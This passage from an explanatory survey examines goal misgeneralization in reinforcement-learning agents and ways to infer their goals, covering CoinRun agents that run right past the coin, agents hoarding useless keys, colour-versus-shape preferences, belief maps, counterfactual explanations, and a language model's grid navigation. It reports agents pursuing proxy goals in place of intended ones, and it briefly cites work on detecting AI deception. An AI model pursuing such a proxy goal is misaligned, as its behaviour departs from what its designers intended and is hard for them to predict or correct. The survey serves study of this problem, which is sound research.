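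An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To estimate how often, the researchers made the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed a visible coin somewhat less often than in this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze game where the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

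*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains how a wrong goal can survive training. If levels in which the wrong goal conflicts with the intended one are rare enough, an agent with the wrong goal loses very little reward on average. The paper proves that training which approximately maximises average reward can therefore produce such an agent. It also proves that training to minimise the largest expected *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is robust to this problem.

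An agent can also learn a wrong goal that is a means to the right one. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, agents needed keys to open chests but were rewarded only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

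To distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two models of the agent's trajectory τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)
p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The upper sum runs over reward functions R that the agent might be pursuing, and the lower sum runs over *devices* d, which are policies that follow a rule without pursuing anything. The η's are prior probabilities. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low but the upper model fits its behaviour better on average than the lower model does.

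The definition was checked in a small grid world. When a policy went to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about eight million times more probable under the goal model than under the device model. When a policy got stuck after its starting position changed, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only 0.07. The calculation requires a list of candidate goals with prior probabilities, and it soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

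### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The agent seems to have learned to seek yellow things rather than lines.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so the original test had varied visibility along with colour and shape. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line.

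However, when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. A preference for yellow over shape does not predict this. They attribute the result to the way an agent receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. If it relies on the green grid, a green line looks the same as the yellow one did in training, while a red line barely appears in that grid.

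They tested this with 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. An agent's preference for a green line over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves the other 44% unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

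These agents differed only in the random seed used in training, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes, so a claim about what one agent seeks may be false of another. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only Agent-439 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents occur once in 500 training runs, a researcher who trained 100 agents would have an 82% chance of finding none. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched many measurements for oddities, so they were likely to find some agent that was unique in some respect.

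*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also offers trained agents pairs of objects and counts their choices. It aims to predict these preferences from an agent's training history.

### What an agent's learned values leave out

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that one cannot, in general, tell which outcome an agent intends from its Q-values (its estimates of long-term reward). They define the intended outcome as the future states that the agent took into account when it learned to value an action.

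Their proof uses a small example. An agent starts in state s₀, where action a₀ leads to s₁ and action a₁ leads to s₂. In s₁, action a₀ earns a reward of 2 and a₁ earns 1. In s₂, these rewards are swapped. There are no other rewards, no discounting and no chance events. Both actions in s₀ therefore have a Q-value of 2, so one cannot tell from the Q-values whether the agent expects to pass through s₁ or s₂.

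From this they conclude that no method applied after training can be guaranteed to recover the intended outcome whenever a task has more than one optimal policy. They assume that the agent learns by estimating values and that the explainer works from those values.

The example supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem's wording suggests. Someone who has all the Q-values and knows where each action leads can trace the best action from each state. Here, a₀ leads to s₁ and then to the reward of 2. The proof rules out reading the path from a single value or predicting it from other agents with similar values.

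Tracing the path also shows what an agent learned to expect, which can differ from what it does now. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going over 21. Simulating new games would show its real chance of going over, but not its mistaken expectation.

Their solution is to record the expectations during training. Whenever the program updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a *belief map* H:

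Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a)]
H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α · [1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. H(s, a) is a table of the expected number of future visits to every state–action pair, with later visits discounted. 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else.

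In the example, the map for a₀ in s₀ has a 1 for that pair and a 1 for a₀ in s₁. The map for a₁ in s₀ has a 1 for that pair and a 1 for a₁ in s₂. The maps show different paths even though the Q-values are equal.

Yau and colleagues prove that multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the Q-value, provided the tables of Q-values and expected visits both start at zero. The equation then holds at the start, and each update preserves it. The proof also requires a separate table entry for every state-action pair, and a reward that depends only on the state and action. Neural networks start with random weights, so the guarantee fails for them and the map of expected visits is an approximation.

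In every CoinRun training level, the agent reaches the coin and the wall together, so even a perfect belief map would contain both. The map shows where the agent expects to go, but an experimenter still has to separate the coin from the wall to find out which one the agent pursues.

### Mechanistic and goal-based explanations

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that generates two kinds of explanation for self-driving cars. In one scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When asked why the car changed lanes, CEMA gives the *teleological* (goal-based) answer that doing so decreases the time to the goal. When asked why that is faster, it gives the *mechanistic* answer that the other vehicle is slower and is decelerating.

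CEMA derives both answers from simulations. It goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways events could have continued. The car changes lanes in only some of them.

- For the goal-based answer, it compares the average journey time, acceleration, collisions and so on between the two groups, and cites the largest difference. If journeys took 20 seconds on average with the lane change and 26 without it (invented numbers), it would cite the time saved.
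- For the mechanistic answer, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles do, and cites the behaviour with the greatest weight.

"Mechanistic" here refers to events outside the car, so in the ordering by depth such an explanation ranks with input features.

The answers agreed with experts' explanations in four driving scenarios, and CEMA still found the main causes in a version with 20 vehicles. The 200 participants in a study rated its explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other people.

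The goal-based answers are credible partly because the researchers knew the car's goals. Its planner explicitly scores journey time, collisions and the other quantities that CEMA compares. With an agent whose goals are unknown, the same calculation would find the main consequence of an action, which may be a side effect. In CoinRun's training levels, running to the right greatly increases the chance of getting the coin, but the agent was not pursuing the coin.

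### Explaining a learned reward function

Sometimes the reward function needs explaining because a program has learned it from examples of human behaviour. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user part of a recorded run, an alternative that starts in the same state, and the average reward for each. If a car gets an average reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user may suspect that the function penalises swerving.

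They score each pair by six criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward |
| Proximity | Similar states and actions in the two trajectories |
| Diversity | Differences from the pairs already shown, for example in length or starting time |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
| Realisticness | A high reward for the alternative compared with the original |
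| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The paper's best search method builds a tree of possible continuations from every state in the run and keeps the pair with the highest total, which is a weighted sum. A faster method departs from the recorded run for a few steps and then follows the policy. It took about 5 seconds per pair, compared with about 15 for the tree search.

They tested the pairs on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building in a grid world. A neural network stood in for the human user. It received 46 features of each trajectory, such as the average distance to an object, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the rewards. On new trajectories, its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, or 36% of the variation. Pairs from the tree search were the most informative, and randomly generated pairs were much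 less so. Giving more weight to validity helped the most.

The best weights for people may well differ, because a person cannot compare dozens of features at once as a neural network can. Wehner and colleagues list among their limitations that they had no human participants and used only one reward function. Even someone who completely understood the reward function would still not know the goal of an agent trained on it. In CoinRun, the reward function was very simple, but the agent still learned to pursue something else.

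### How much does observed behaviour reveal?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate what an observer could infer about an agent under favourable assumptions. They assume that the agent acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment, and that it always chooses the action it expects to be best. They also assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows what the agent is maximising. They call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

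In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. The AI must now treat patients after another drug fixes their blood pressure at that level. Among the original 40%, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 across all patients. But the data do not show what the AI expects for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure. Those patients could raise or lower the advantage by up to 0.6, so the AI's preference for treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

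If the agent knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any action. The same is true if the agent may be pursuing a proxy with no known relation to the intended objective. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the possibilities, which is a reason to run experiments as well as collect records.

A short record of behaviour is even less informative. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer an agent's desires, beliefs and current goal from its path, and notes that the early part of a path fits several combinations of them. It makes the inference possible by assuming that agents take nearly the shortest route to their goals.

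Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, could find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating the grid, mirroring it, or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly change its performance. An agent that had merely learned to move right would have done worse after these changes.

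Useless keys did affect the model. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. In another type of grid, it picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The 17% is weak evidence by itself, because an agent can cross a key's square by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, though in different mazes. Stronger evidence is that 75% of the model's wrong moves in the second type of grid were towards the key.

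Arghal and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with a mistaken picture of where things were. Some of these moves could be right by chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. When the researchers altered the internal activity, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not yet shown that the reconstructed grid causes the moves.

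### Does goal language add anything?

Suppose an experimenter has shown that the CoinRun agent runs to the right-hand end wherever the coin is. This is a strong explanation of the agent's route across coin positions. It is debatable whether saying "its goal is to move right" adds anything to that explanation.

The main argument that counterfactuals can show an agent's goal is that knowing the goal helps people predict what the agent will do. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, even if bears have no such belief. In CoinRun, too, the candidate goals led to different predictions about what the agent would do at a wall it could pass through, which could not have been predicted from a list of results with solid walls.

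Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, accept that attributing intentions to opaque agents can be dangerous, and propose a way to test such attributions. A person suggests a goal, and the program uses recorded behaviour to estimate the probability that the agent will achieve it from its current state. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the agent counts as intending the goal. With a lower threshold, the method explains more of the behaviour but is wrong more often. In a cooking game, an agent standing at a finished pot with a dish in its hands had a 0.505 probability of serving the soup. With a threshold of 0.5, it counted as intending to serve, although it would fail almost half the time.

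This measure cannot distinguish a goal from a side effect. In the CoinRun training levels, a capable agent almost always reaches both the coin and the wall, so by this measure it intends to reach both.

Goal language can imply more than the evidence supports. "It seeks yellow things" was a reasonable summary of the maze results, but it gave the wrong prediction for many agents when the line was green. A description of which objects the agents chose in which mazes would have remained true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that animals at least have drives we can guess, such as feeding and fleeing. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

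Describing an agent as having a goal is useful when it predicts behaviour that nobody has tested yet, and the experimenter should state that prediction. The CoinRun agent, for example, could be tested on a mirror-image level, with the start on the right and the coin and end wall on the left. If its goal is to move right, it should press against the right-hand edge, but if its goal is to reach the far end of the level, it should run left.
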